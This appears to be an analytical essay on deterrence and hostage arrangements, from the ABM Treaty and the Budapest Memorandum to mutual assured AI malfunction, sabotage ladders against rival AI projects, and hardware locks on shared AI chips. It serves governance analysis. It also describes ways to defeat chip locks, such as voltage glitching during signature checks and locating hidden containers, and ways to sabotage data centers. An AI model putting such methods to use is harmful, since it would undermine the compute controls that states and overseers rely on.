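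### How the ABM Treaty kept cities exposed

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down missiles in flight. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972) in Moscow on 26 May, and it took effect that October. Each side promised not to build a defense of its whole territory, but it could protect two areas, one around its capital and one around a group of missile silos. Each area could have a radius of 150 kilometers and no more than 100 interceptors. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, the two sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometers apart. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) explains that this distance kept them from forming a regional defense.

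Other articles made it hard to expand a small system quickly. They banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outward, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors. Large radars take years to build, so the other side would have plenty of warning of an illegal one.

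In July 1974 the two governments cut the allowance to one area each. The United States kept its silo site and gave up the right to defend Washington, while the Soviet Union kept its site around Moscow. Each could switch once between defending its capital and defending a silo site.

These limits were strict because even a weak defense can upset the balance if the side that has it strikes first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads and one also has 100 perfect interceptors covering the whole country. If the rival fires everything, 900 warheads get through. But if the defended side attacks first and destroys 900 of the rival's warheads on the ground, its interceptors can stop the remaining 100, and its people are no longer hostages. Interceptors around silos are less of a problem because they protect the means of retaliation and leave the cities exposed.

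The ABM Treaty had no penalty clause. Each side watched the other with its own satellites, promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately conceal its work, and took complaints to a joint commission. In 1983 the United States spotted by satellite a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar. Holding cities hostage helped to deter a nuclear attack, but it could not deter a breach this small, because no American leader would have attacked a Soviet city over a radar.

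Either side could leave the ABM Treaty with six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, citing the danger of missile attacks by terrorists and hostile smaller states, and the treaty ended in June 2002. Russia still had thousands of warheads, far more than the planned American defenses could stop, so both populations remained exposed. In 2018 Vladimir Putin unveiled weapons designed to evade missile defenses and presented them as a response to the American withdrawal.

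### The case for defense

Many people thought it perverse to treat leaving cities undefended as a good thing. At a summit in 1967, the American defense secretary, Robert McNamara, urged limits on missile defenses. By his account, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, answered angrily that defense was moral and offense immoral. Ronald Reagan took a similar view in 1983, when he called for a defense that would make nuclear missiles obsolete.

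Amadae (2015) contrasts Schelling's defense of mutual assured destruction with a rival school that included Albert Wohlstetter, Colin Gray and Herman Kahn. The political scientist Robert Jervis linked that school to deterrence by denial, which means convincing an enemy that its attack would fail. Denial has an advantage over punishment because it doesn't depend on the victim's willingness to retaliate. After a limited attack, a president whose cities were still standing might decide not to retaliate, because the enemy could then destroy them. An enemy who expected this would not fear the threat of retaliation. A defense also helps against a missile launched by accident, which deterrence can't prevent.

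Whether defense is safer depends on how it changes the risk of war. Suppose that with both populations exposed, the chance of nuclear war is 1 in 1,000 a year and a war would kill 100 million people. The expected loss is then 100,000 lives a year. A defense that halved the deaths from a war would cut this to 50,000 if the chance of war stayed the same. If the race to build it made war twice as likely, the expected loss would still be 100,000 lives a year, and if it made war three times as likely, the loss would rise to 150,000.

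The case for mutual vulnerability is stronger when both sides have large arsenals. Each side could usually add warheads and decoys more cheaply than the other could add interceptors, and a side that expected to lose its deterrent would have a reason to fight before the other's defense was ready. Critics of mutual vulnerability have a stronger case when the defense is aimed at a small arsenal. A hundred interceptors might stop most of an attack from a country with ten missiles without reducing Russia's ability to retaliate very much.

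### Ukraine's warheads and the Budapest Memorandum

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic warheads were in Ukraine, which made its arsenal the third largest in the world. Ukraine agreed to give them up and join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. It handed them to Russia, the neighbor it had most reason to fear. They were to go to disarmament facilities there, according to Russia Matters' *Budapest Memorandum on Security Assurances*.

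In return, Russia, Britain and the United States signed the *Memorandum on Security Assurances* (1994) in Budapest. They "reaffirmed" commitments to respect Ukraine's borders, refrain from force and economic coercion, and not use nuclear weapons against it except in narrow circumstances. Most of these duties already existed under the United Nations Charter and other agreements. The name was also ambiguous, because the English title refers to assurances while the Russian and Ukrainian titles use the word for guarantees, and all three texts are equally valid.

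The three powers also promised to seek help from the UN Security Council if Ukraine became the victim of aggression "in which nuclear weapons are used". Encyclopedia of Ukraine's *Budapest Memorandum* describes this as a duty to call on the UN in the event of aggression, but the text most naturally covers only nuclear attacks and threats. Under either reading, Russia could veto whatever the Council proposed. The parties promised to consult one another as well, but the memorandum sets no penalty for a state that breaks its promises. Ukraine registered the memorandum with the UN in October 2014, seven months after Russia annexed Crimea.

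Russia had valuable assets within Ukraine's reach, although it had not pledged them. In the 1990s most of its gas exports to Europe crossed Ukrainian territory. Before breaking its promise, Russia reduced h by building pipelines around Ukraine, including Nord Stream, which opened under the Baltic Sea in 2011. Its Black Sea Fleet had bases in Crimea, but Russian troops stationed there helped to seize the peninsula, which shows that an asset that comes with its owner's soldiers can threaten the host instead of reassuring it.

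Specialists disagree about whether Ukraine gave up a usable deterrent. Moscow controlled the launch codes, so Ukraine could not simply have fired the missiles. They were built to reach the United States and were poorly suited to targets in nearby parts of Russia. Ukraine lacked the facilities to carry out the regular maintenance the warheads needed. If it had kept them, both Washington and Moscow would have put it under heavy pressure.

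Ukraine had physical custody of the weapons, and it had skilled engineers and factories that had built Soviet missiles. Given time, its engineers might have bypassed the codes or reused the nuclear material. But Russia might have attacked before they finished because Ukraine was about to become much harder to coerce, which is the motive Powell describes.

Ukraine didn't have the codes for the warheads, but it still obtained reactor fuel from Russia and American money for dismantling in exchange for them. A state that holds a partner's AI chips but not the keys that unlock them would be in a similar position. It could refuse to return the chips and might eventually get them working, but it couldn't count on them in a crisis.

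Nobody can know whether a Ukrainian arsenal would have prevented the invasions of 2014 and 2022. The exchange was unequal either way, because Ukraine's concession was permanent and the memorandum set no penalty for Russia if it broke its promises.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Advanced AI may make states vulnerable in a new way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that no great power will stand by while a rival builds superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all mental tasks. If the rival loses control of its system, every state is in danger, and if it keeps control, it may be able to dominate the others. On this argument, states will threaten to disable any project that looks like a bid for dominance. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) and describes the possible attacks as a ladder of escalation.

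1. Spies find out what a rival is building.
2. Insiders or hackers secretly tamper with its data, chips or training software, so that the finished system disappoints.
3. Open cyberattacks hit the cooling or power supply of its data centers.
4. Missiles or other weapons destroy the data centers or their power plants.
5. The conflict spreads to assets that have nothing to do with AI.

The first four rungs work differently from a threat to bomb cities. Like the destruction of the data centers in the AI 2040 plan, they take away the gain from a breach as well as the hostage. Let h be the value of the project, G the gain from a successful bid for dominance, and q the chance that rivals disable the project first. A state that makes the bid gains G with probability 1 − q and loses h with probability q. It holds back if

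q > G ÷ (G + h).

If h is 100 and G is 900, q must be above 90 percent. That is demanding, but an ordinary hostage worth 100 could never deter a gain of 900, even if its owner was certain to lose it. If G is only 100, a 50 percent chance of sabotage is enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues think great powers are already close to this situation, because AI projects need huge data centers that hypersonic missiles can destroy. Burying the data centers would take three to five times as long as building them on the surface and raise costs to several hundred billion dollars. It would also make expansion very difficult, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. Like the ABM Treaty's negotiators, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to build such defenses, partly because even rumors of a fortified project could cause alarm. Some governments may still be tempted to build them.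 After Iran's attacks on data centers in the Gulf, the UAE began to consider underground halls for its own campus.

The authors deny that they recommend attacks, and compare themselves with Cold War analysts who described mutual assured destruction without wanting a nuclear war. They do recommend better preparation for cyberattacks, so that states don't have to use missiles. They don't expect the standoff to last forever, and would prefer it to end with several powers jointly supervising a slow, cautious path to superintelligence and sharing its benefits.

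### Can rivals find the project in time?

Critics soon asked whether threats of sabotage meet the usual conditions for deterrence. *Refining MAIM*, a critique by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cited in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), set out to identify the changes needed to meet those conditions.

The attacker first has to know what a data center is being used for. A large one is easy to see from space, but the same building can be used to serve customers or to train a dangerous new model. Harack and colleagues note that even detailed data on power use inside a data center can't yet show reliably what its chips are doing. They also assume, as a deliberately pessimistic case, that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites with little loss of efficiency, which would leave a rival with no single building to watch or destroy.

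Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on espionage to solve this problem. They think a spy could get into most AI companies using only an unknown flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program. Rivals can also use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Eventually, AI systems might examine a project's code on site and report only whether it breaks the rules, so inspectors would learn no secrets. Spying may well reveal that a big project exists, but judging how close it is to success is much harder, especially when the developers themselves are unsure.

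The attack must also be well timed. If states strike early, they will hit many harmless projects, and complying will no longer protect a project from attack. If they wait for clear evidence, they may be too late. The paper itself warns that progress could become very fast once AI systems do most of the research on their successors. If the last stage takes two months and reliable intelligence arrives after three, the threat of sabotage will not deter the project.

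A successful attack may only delay a project. The owner can repair its data center or build another, and the fastest plans for building a large one allow about a year. Suppose a determined state tries five times and its rivals have an 80 percent chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that they stop all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The state would lose a lot of money on the failed attempts, but a government that wants dominance badly enough might accept this.

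Training runs often fail on their own, which helps a secret saboteur hide but weakens sabotage as a deterrent. A state that blames a sabotaged run on a software bug doesn't learn that its rivals are willing to act. It could also blame rivals for a real bug and retaliate against an attack that never happened. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that each side's readiness to sabotage must be common knowledge. This helps with deterrence in general, but it doesn't help a state identify who caused a particular failure.

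### The risk of escalation

A state that bombs a data center in a nuclear-armed country can't be sure what will follow. Schelling argued that a threat is less credible if carrying it out would hurt the state that made it, so a leader might hesitate at the fourth rung even if spies had found the project in time. To limit the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make the rungs of the ladder clear in advance, build large data centers far from cities, and spare rivals' data centers that only run consumer services. These measures would reduce casualties and misunderstandings, but the attacked state might still see the loss of its best AI project as a threat to its survival. The enormous stakes make the threat of an attack credible, but they also make retaliation more likely.

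Because of this danger, work from 2026 proposes alternatives intended to be safer than sabotage. Patell and Guest suggest pledging chips so that a preventive attack is unnecessary, and the AI 2040 plan would make data centers vulnerable by agreement rather than through missiles and spies.

The objection to that plan, that each side can destroy the other's data centers only if it is willing to lose its own, also applies to MAIM, but not equally to both sides. If A's data centers are worth 300 and its rival's are worth 100, A loses three times as much in an exchange of attacks. The state that is behind has less to lose, so its threat is easier to believe. This suits an arrangement meant to restrain the leader, but it also tempts the weaker side to attack merely to slow the leader down.

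### Exposed laboratories and hidden machines

A first strike would be more attractive if a state's defenses ran on the same data centers as its AI research, because one attack could disable both. Harack and colleagues sketch a way to separate the two. States would develop new AI only in large data centers at known locations, while finished systems, including military ones, could run on chips in hidden shipping containers.

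A state that started to leave the agreement would put its development sites at risk. But an attacker could not expect to destroy all the containers, so the victim would probably keep some ability to fight back. The arrangement is structured much like the nuclear balance.

| Arrangement | What stays exposed | What survives to strike back |
|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | Most cities | Submarines and some missiles on land |
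| Mutual assured AI malfunction | AI data centers | Existing weapons and cyber forces |
| Known development sites | Data centers that develop AI | AI systems in hidden containers, plus existing weapons |

The containers would need checks of their own, or a state could use them to develop AI in secret. Both sides would inspect the machines before the owner sealed the container and moved it. Sensors would then send evidence that nobody had tampered with the chips. This evidence would travel through the owner's network so that the signal didn't reveal the container's location. If contact was lost for longer than an agreed time, the owner would have to bring the container back for inspection. A rival might still find the container by setting off a small earthquake or an electromagnetic pulse and timing when the sensors registered it. The authors suggest shielding and less precise sensors as protection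 against this, and describe the whole idea as highly speculative.

The scheme draws on work by the political scientist Thomas Chadefaux on why states might bargain over the sources of future power before that power shifts. States may also accept limits on what they build in peacetime more readily than limits on how they use finished weapons. However, the scheme assumes that only the development of AI, rather than its use, can greatly change the balance of power. This may be wrong if finished systems can do AI research or carry out large cyberattacks. A state with enough hidden containers could then gain a great deal without using its exposed sites.

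Once the joint system works, A could also move copies of it into hidden containers before exploiting B and C. Destroying the development site would stop A from building a successor, but A could keep using the system it already had.

### What a partner without its own program could threaten

B and C closed their AI programs when they joined the three-state project, so A can't retaliate against their data centers. But closing the programs doesn't give B and C a way to hurt A.

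If B has nuclear weapons, it could threaten to let a dispute escalate. Schelling showed that a threat can create a risk of disaster rather than promise certain disaster. Suppose each side would lose 10,000 in a war, in the units of the example, and B takes steps that create a 1 percent chance of war. Each side's expected loss is then 100, which is more than the 80 A demanded. B would be risking more than it could save, so A has good reason to think B is bluffing. If A tried to dominate B completely and B stood to lose 1,000, the same risk would be worth taking for B. Mutual vulnerability may therefore protect a nuclear-armed partner from conquest but do little to protect it from an unfair bill.

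Sabotage is easier, since B's engineers work inside the project and may know its weak points, and a capable intelligence service could attack the data center's cooling or power. A can reduce this danger by sending the engineers home before it makes its demand. B has also put its own chips and money into the data center, so a successful attack would destroy part of what B wants to recover.

B could instead threaten to tell A's rivals what A is doing. A great power that fears A might then disable the project. This threat is much stronger than any B can make alone, but B can't control what happens next. An outsider may see a bid for dominance even while A is treating its partners fairly. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an international consortium as a milder variant of seeking a monopoly on advanced AI. If an outsider attacked the project on that suspicion, B and C would lose their investment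 even though no partner had broken the agreement.

B's best threat in a dispute over money is probably to withhold something A needs. The Netherlands, for example, is home to ASML, the only company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Suppose B supplies a vital component, and stopping deliveries would cost A 30 a month and B only 5. After three months A has lost 90, more than the 80 it hoped to extract from B, while B has lost 15. B can start with a short delay and resume deliveries as soon as A backs down, so A has reason to take the threat seriously.

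This leverage is strongest while the project is growing and A keeps needing new equipment. It weakens once A has enough chips to run the finished system, or if that system helps A make the component itself. A could also stockpile before making any demand, much as Russia built pipelines that bypassed Ukraine.

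## A joint AI project with data centers in several member states

B's threats in the three-state example are weak because everything the project owns is in A. If B and C hosted data centers too, each member could seize something that belonged to the others. Several proposals for joint AI projects discuss where to build data centers, and some would put the hardware in more than one country.

### Where the proposals would build

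Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) offers the most concrete design, a US-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The US would own 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent between them. Later investors could buy 23 percent, and countries that agreed not to train advanced models of their own would share the last 10 percent.

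Half the compute would be in the US and half in other founding countries. Forethought suggests putting half in the US because this makes the plan more attractive to Washington and because electricity is generally cheaper and easier to expand there. Other safeguards address the risk that the US might take over the data centers once AGI exists. Leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches at the sites. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the model weights and split them among the founders, so that nobody could use them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed.

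The kill switches matter because ordinary votes could not restrain the US. Under the draft treaty, enforcement requires two-thirds of the votes, and votes depend on ownership, so the US could block any penalty against itself. The design does not specify whether one founder could use a kill switch alone. If one founder could, Germany could halt the project over a disputed bill, but if all nine founders had to agree, the US would again have a veto.

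Forethought modeled this structure on Intelsat, the organization that built the first global satellite communications system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the US started in 1964 with about 60 percent of the votes and a commitment to renegotiate later. It kept that commitment, and agreements that took effect in 1973 capped its share at 40 percent. Members could own their ground stations, but these were of little use without the satellites, which were in orbit, where no member's police could reach them. Intelsat shows that a dominant partner can give up power on schedule without having posted a hostage, though satellites did not offer the US a decisive strategic advantage over its allies.

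Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) propose in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* putting all advanced AI research in one highly secure facility and banning it everywhere else. They suggest a neutral country such as Singapore, which has technical expertise, a stable government and good relations with both the US and China. They also consider a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would be somewhat less secure and harder to control. A single neutral site keeps the project out of reach of its most powerful members' police, but leaves all of them vulnerable to the host.

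Other plans are called "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Hausenloy and colleagues cite CERN as a project that keeps control of its technology by concentrating the equipment in one place. The European Commission has also compared its AI Gigafactories to CERN, although it would spread these large computing clusters across the EU. The Commission received 76 expressions of interest in June 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that nobody had started building a year later.

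Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies to approve one another's AI infrastructure faster. They find that companies choose sites mainly by how soon they can switch the chips on. In their financial model, a one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American data center about $550 million, or 5.5 percent of its lifetime value, which is more than it would lose if electricity prices doubled. A typical project takes about 24 months in the US and 42 in Germany. The extra 18 months in Germany would therefore cost a data center roughly 8 percent of its value.

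European countries already share supercomputers through EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU and participating states. National computing centers compete to host the machines, and each winner signs a hosting agreement. EuroHPC owns its largest machines, while the host runs them. The EU pays up to half the cost, and the funders divide the computing time in proportion to what they paid. LUMI, for example, is in Kajaani in northern Finland, and Finland shares its part of the machine's time with ten other countries, including Norway and Switzerland. Other large machines are in Italy, Spain and Germany.

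A Finnish government that seized the LUMI supercomputer would risk losing access to the shared machines in other member states. It would also be breaking EU law to gain a computer that will soon be out of date, so the arrangement hardly needs mutual hostages to deter a seizure.

No joint project is known to use the location of its computers as security against reneging. Forethought's proposal comes closest, but it relies on the kill switches and the divided weights, and it would choose the American sites for other reasons. Any hostages would be a side effect, as with Urenco's enrichment plants. Siting is used as security in plans for rivals, such as the AI 2040 scenario's data centers in Mongolia and Canada.

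### What a reneging host gains and loses

Suppose A, B and C start again. Each pays 30, and together they buy chips worth 90. Each owns a third of the chips at every site. If one member reneges, it seizes its partners' chips on its territory, and the partners seize its chips on their territory. Assume for now that seized chips are worth as much to the host as to their owners, so α is 1.

Suppose there are three equal sites of 30 units each, and A's site holds 10 of its own units and 20 of its partners'. If A reneges, it seizes those 20 units but loses the 10 it owns in each of the other two countries. It gains and loses 20 units, so the hostages don't deter it from reneging.

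If A hosts 50 and the others host 20 each, A gains 20 by breaking the agreement, because it seizes 33.3 and loses only 13.3.

After a breach, A has everything on its own soil and nothing abroad. When α is 1, its net loss is therefore

what A paid − what A hosts.

The members have paid 90 in total and host 90 in total, so these net losses always add up to zero. If one member would lose by reneging, at least one other would gain. To make reneging a loss for every member, the partners must put some of the chips outside the member states. If they put 30 in a neutral country and 20 in each member state, any member that reneged would lose 10.

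Hardware locks are another solution. If a lock makes the partners' chips useless to a host that seizes them, α falls to 0, and a host that reneges just loses what it owns abroad.

| Sites | Who reneges | Seizes | Loses abroad | Net result, no locks (α = 1) | Net result, partners' chips locked (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30, 30, 30 | Any member | 20 | 20 | 0 | −20 |
| 50, 20, 20 | Host of 50 | 33.3 | 13.3 | +20 | −13.3 |
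| 50, 20, 20 | Host of 20 | 13.3 | 23.3 | −10 | −23.3 |
| 20, 20, 20, and 30 in a neutral country | Any member | 13.3 | 23.3 | −10 | −23.3 |

Without locks, no member should host a larger share of the chips than it has paid for. With locks, members that pay equally should still host equally, because the largest host has the least to lose abroad. If A builds as fast as the US, moving 20 of its 50 to countries that build as slowly as Germany would lose about 1.6 through delay. That seems a small loss for removing a gain of 20, unless a rival project is close behind.

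The locks don't have to be perfect. The host of 50 reaches its break-even point if the seized chips keep 40 percent of their value, since 0.4 × 33.3 is 13.3. The same is true if the locks are complete but the host has a 40 percent chance of defeating them.

A stronger lock would also shut down the chips that A owns on its own soil, so A would lose its whole 30 wherever the sites were. Siting would matter only if the lock failed. In that case, A would break even under equal siting and come out 20 ahead if it hosted 50.

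In Forethought's design, if ownership applies equally to every site, the US owns 52 percent of the chips and hosts 50 percent. Without locks, it would lose a net 2 percent of the project's chips by leaving. If its partners' chips on American soil were locked, it would lose the 26 percent it owns abroad, and a kill switch covering the entire American half would raise the loss to 52 percent. The other eight founders would own 15 percent and host 50 percent, so without locks they could leave as a group and gain chips equal to 35 percent of the project's total. The design guards against an American takeover, but its investors should also worry about the other hosts.

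Even under the best of these arrangements, a member that reneges can lose no more than it paid in. When A hosted everything in the original example, it stood to gain 160 from hold-up, so the threat of losing 20 or 30 would hardly have stopped it. But spreading the sites also reduces what A can gain, because B and C keep two data centers worth a combined 60, where they can run any copy of the model they hold. Spreading the sites may therefore protect B and C more by letting them keep operating than by punishing A.

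### How a hardware lock would work

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a security system called a FlexHEG. It would mainly let states prove how they use their chips without revealing secrets, but it could also be used to lock the chips.

1. The manufacturer seals an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.
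2. The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure and can stop the AI chip from running.
3. Every three months or so, the guarantee processor needs a software update with digital signatures from whoever controls the rules. Without one, it blocks the AI chip.
4. If someone tries to open the enclosure, sensors trigger a response that wipes the secret keys. It can also blow microscopic fuses on the AI chip and ruin it for good.

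If any two of the three partners can approve an update and A seizes the site it hosts, B and C can stop signing updates for the chips there and keep signing them for the chips at their own sites.

The lock would take effect only when the seized chips' last update expired, so A could run them until then. Nobody can trigger the self-destruct response remotely, which prevents misuse. If chips are useful for four years, three months is about 6 percent of their life, which puts α at roughly 0.06. α would be higher if A needed only those three months to finish an important model. Monthly updates would reduce α to about 0.02, but a short dispute over the next update could then stop everyone's chips.

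If every member had to sign, any one of them could hold up the others, so *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that a single signature might be enough to extend the current version. The lock would then no longer serve as security against seizure, since A could extend the version on its own chips. Alternatively, chips with an expired update could fall back to limited tasks, such as running models that the members have already approved. An honest member could then keep its services going during a quarrel, but so could a member that reneged, which raises α.

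Partners also have to trust whoever makes the locks. If A's companies build them, B and C may suspect a hidden way to bypass them. Rival groups of states could each design the enclosures for the other's chips, so that neither would want to design a weak one. This would not work for the guarantee processors, because a hidden flaw might let the designer shut down the other side's chips. Inspectors could also take apart one device in every 1,000. If someone had added 1,000 compromised devices, the sample would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one, but with 100 compromised devices the chance falls to about 10 percent.

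The same paper says that a shared international project would not directly need FlexHEGs, because its members would not be hiding their work from one another. This overlooks the fact that members can still seize each other's hardware, even if they keep no secrets from one another.

### How close the locks are

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 ways to govern AI through hardware and places enforcement built into chips among the least mature. There are still no working prototypes of on-chip counters that would track how much computing a chip does. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years to deploy them widely. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) gives the same range for developing enclosures that can resist attacks by a state. It adds that the main existing standard for secure hardware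 was not explicitly designed for such powerful attackers.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) roughly estimates that building locks into all the leading chip designs would take 1 to 4 years. Older chips would then remain useful for frontier work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. A shared project could move faster than a treaty covering all the world's chips, because it only has to lock its own. It could buy the first locked chips without waiting for older ones to stop being useful for frontier work.

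New firmware, the low-level code that runs a device, could add a simpler lock to existing chips by making them require permission to keep running. But an attacker with physical access, such as a host that has seized a data center, can sometimes disturb a chip's voltage as it checks a signature and make it accept unauthorized code.

Ansari argues that governments should aim for hardware that reveals tampering, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, rather than hardware that nobody can break into. That standard is sensible for catching a state that cheats in secret, but it does little against a host that has openly sent police into the data center and no longer cares what its partners see. Petrie and Aarne recognize that a lasting commitment requires chips that disable themselves before an attacker gets past the lock.

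Commercial products still only locate chips. Nvidia will require some AI cloud providers outside the US to use a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips. The Chip Security Act would require location checks by law. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that congressional leaders have agreed to attach the act to the annual defense bill, but Congress has not yet passed the bill.

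The act would not let anyone disable a diverted chip, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). Congressman Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill next year that would require advanced chips to check for a valid license. Location checks alone would not help B, which already knows where its seized chips are.

### When a locked agreement is stable

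*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of when two rival blocs would keep an agreement to limit AI. Continued cooperation is worth 1 to each side. If one side defects, both race for dominance. Let W be the value of winning, r the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and w the first defector's chance of winning if it does not. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side defects if

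W × (1 − r) × w < 1.

If W is 1.5 and r is 10 percent, the agreement holds as long as w is below 74 percent. If W is 2, it holds only below 56 percent. When r is greater than 1 − 1/W, which is one-third for a W of 1.5, defection doesn't pay even for a side that is sure to win. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/W, but that doesn't follow from its own inequality.)

Seized chips can break such an agreement by improving the defector's odds of winning. Suppose W is 2, r is 10 percent, and staying is worth 1 to A. If its partners' chips are locked, A has a 50 percent chance of winning, so racing is worth 0.9 and A stays. If A can use the seized chips and its chance rises to 60 percent, racing is worth 1.08 and A leaves. A would still stay if leaving meant losing a hostage abroad worth more than 0.08.

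The model probably understates the appeal of defection, because it treats defeat by a rival as being as bad as catastrophe, while most governments would rather lose a race than lose a nuclear war. According to the paper, locks could also make an agreement less stable. If A secretly found a flaw in the locks, it could free its own chips while its partners' chips stayed locked. If updates also needed A's signature, A could shut down the other two sites by withholding it. Accepting signatures from any two members removes that second danger.

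### Training one model across several countries

The siting arithmetic values each site by adding up its chips, but the sites may be worth more as a complete cluster, because the project can train a larger model on it. Suppose the three equal sites are worth 120 together and 30 each on their own. A's third of the whole is worth 40, so even without locks, A loses 10 if it leaves with its site. B and C, which kept their word, lose 20 between them.

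CERN's main accelerator is an extreme case because its 27-kilometer ring passes under both France and Switzerland, and neither country could run it with only the part beneath its own territory. This keeps α close to 0 without a lock. AI data centers are different because each can do useful work alone.

How much the partners gain from joining their sites depends on whether they can train one model over long distances. Chips that train a model together must keep exchanging updates. An update of a trillion 16-bit numbers would take 16 seconds to send between sites over a line that carries a trillion bits per second. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the sites exchange an update after each one, the chips spend most of their time waiting. If the sites exchange updates only after every 100 steps, the chips spend less than 2 percent of their time waiting.

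In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method of this kind. In their tests on small models, eight groups of chips communicated 500 times less than usual without making the model worse. Google also used several data centers to train the largest of its first Gemini models. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. It kept the chips busy about 83 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent when all the machines were in the US.

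At 83 percent, the project's 90 would do the work of about 75. Members with their own high-speed cables might do better. But Prime Intellect's model was far smaller than frontier models, so its result is weak evidence of how much computing capacity would be lost by training a frontier model across several countries.

The partners could avoid the problem by training at one site and using the others for experiments and running finished models. Sites of equal size would then differ in value as hostages, because the host of the training site could seize the part the others needed most. Efficient long-distance training also has a drawback, because it would let a reneging host combine a seized site with chips it owned elsewhere, which raises α.

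### Aging chips

Operators replace AI chips and servers every three to six years, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues. If a chip's value falls steadily to zero over four years, the hardware worth 20 that A owns abroad would be worth 10 after two years. The project could replace a quarter of its chips every year, but its stock would still be worth, on average, half of what the members paid for it. They would therefore need to buy twice as much hardware to keep hostages of the same value.

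The order of deliveries also matters. Suppose all the chips are two years old and A receives replacements first. A's site is worth 30 again, while the other two are worth 15 each. A could seize 20 and lose only 10. The partners should replace chips at all sites at once, or start with the sites outside the country they trust least.

### Copied weights

A host that has stolen the model weights needs only enough chips to run the model, even if it loses its hardware abroad. If sole control of the model is worth 100 to A, losing hardware worth 20 or 30 will not stop it.

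If FlexHEG chips kept the model's weights on approved devices, a member whose chips had lost their signatures would also lose the use of the model, so the weights could serve as a hostage after all. But a thief may need to break into only one device to extract the model, whereas a host would have to unlock each of its seized chips to use them all, or find a flaw they share.

The same technology could protect B and C from hold-up more directly. A developer could let its partners run a model privately on their own locked chips, with no way for the developer to withdraw it. A could then no longer charge B another 80 for a model that B already had, though it could still demand more for the next version. But a member with permanent access would keep the model even after breaking the agreement, so the partners have to choose between security against hold-up and a penalty for reneging.

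### When several hosts renege together

B and C might also turn against A together. Suppose the three sites are equal and A's chips in B and C are locked. B and C lose the 20 they own in A's country, or 10 each, which is half of what either would lose by acting alone. If any two members can sign updates, B and C can also unlock A's chips for themselves. They then seize 20 and lose 20, so the hostages cancel out again. Making A's signature compulsory would prevent this, but it would let A stall the project by refusing to sign.

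Adding members doesn't solve the problem. In a project of the same size with nine equal members, a member that reneged alone would lose 8.9 if its partners' chips were locked. If eight members reneged together on the ninth, they would lose the same 8.9 in total, or about 1.1 each.

A neutral site gives better protection. With 20 in each member state and 30 in a neutral country, B and C have paid 60 and host 40. If the neutral host sided with A, they would lose 20 by turning on A, even if every chip they seized worked perfectly.
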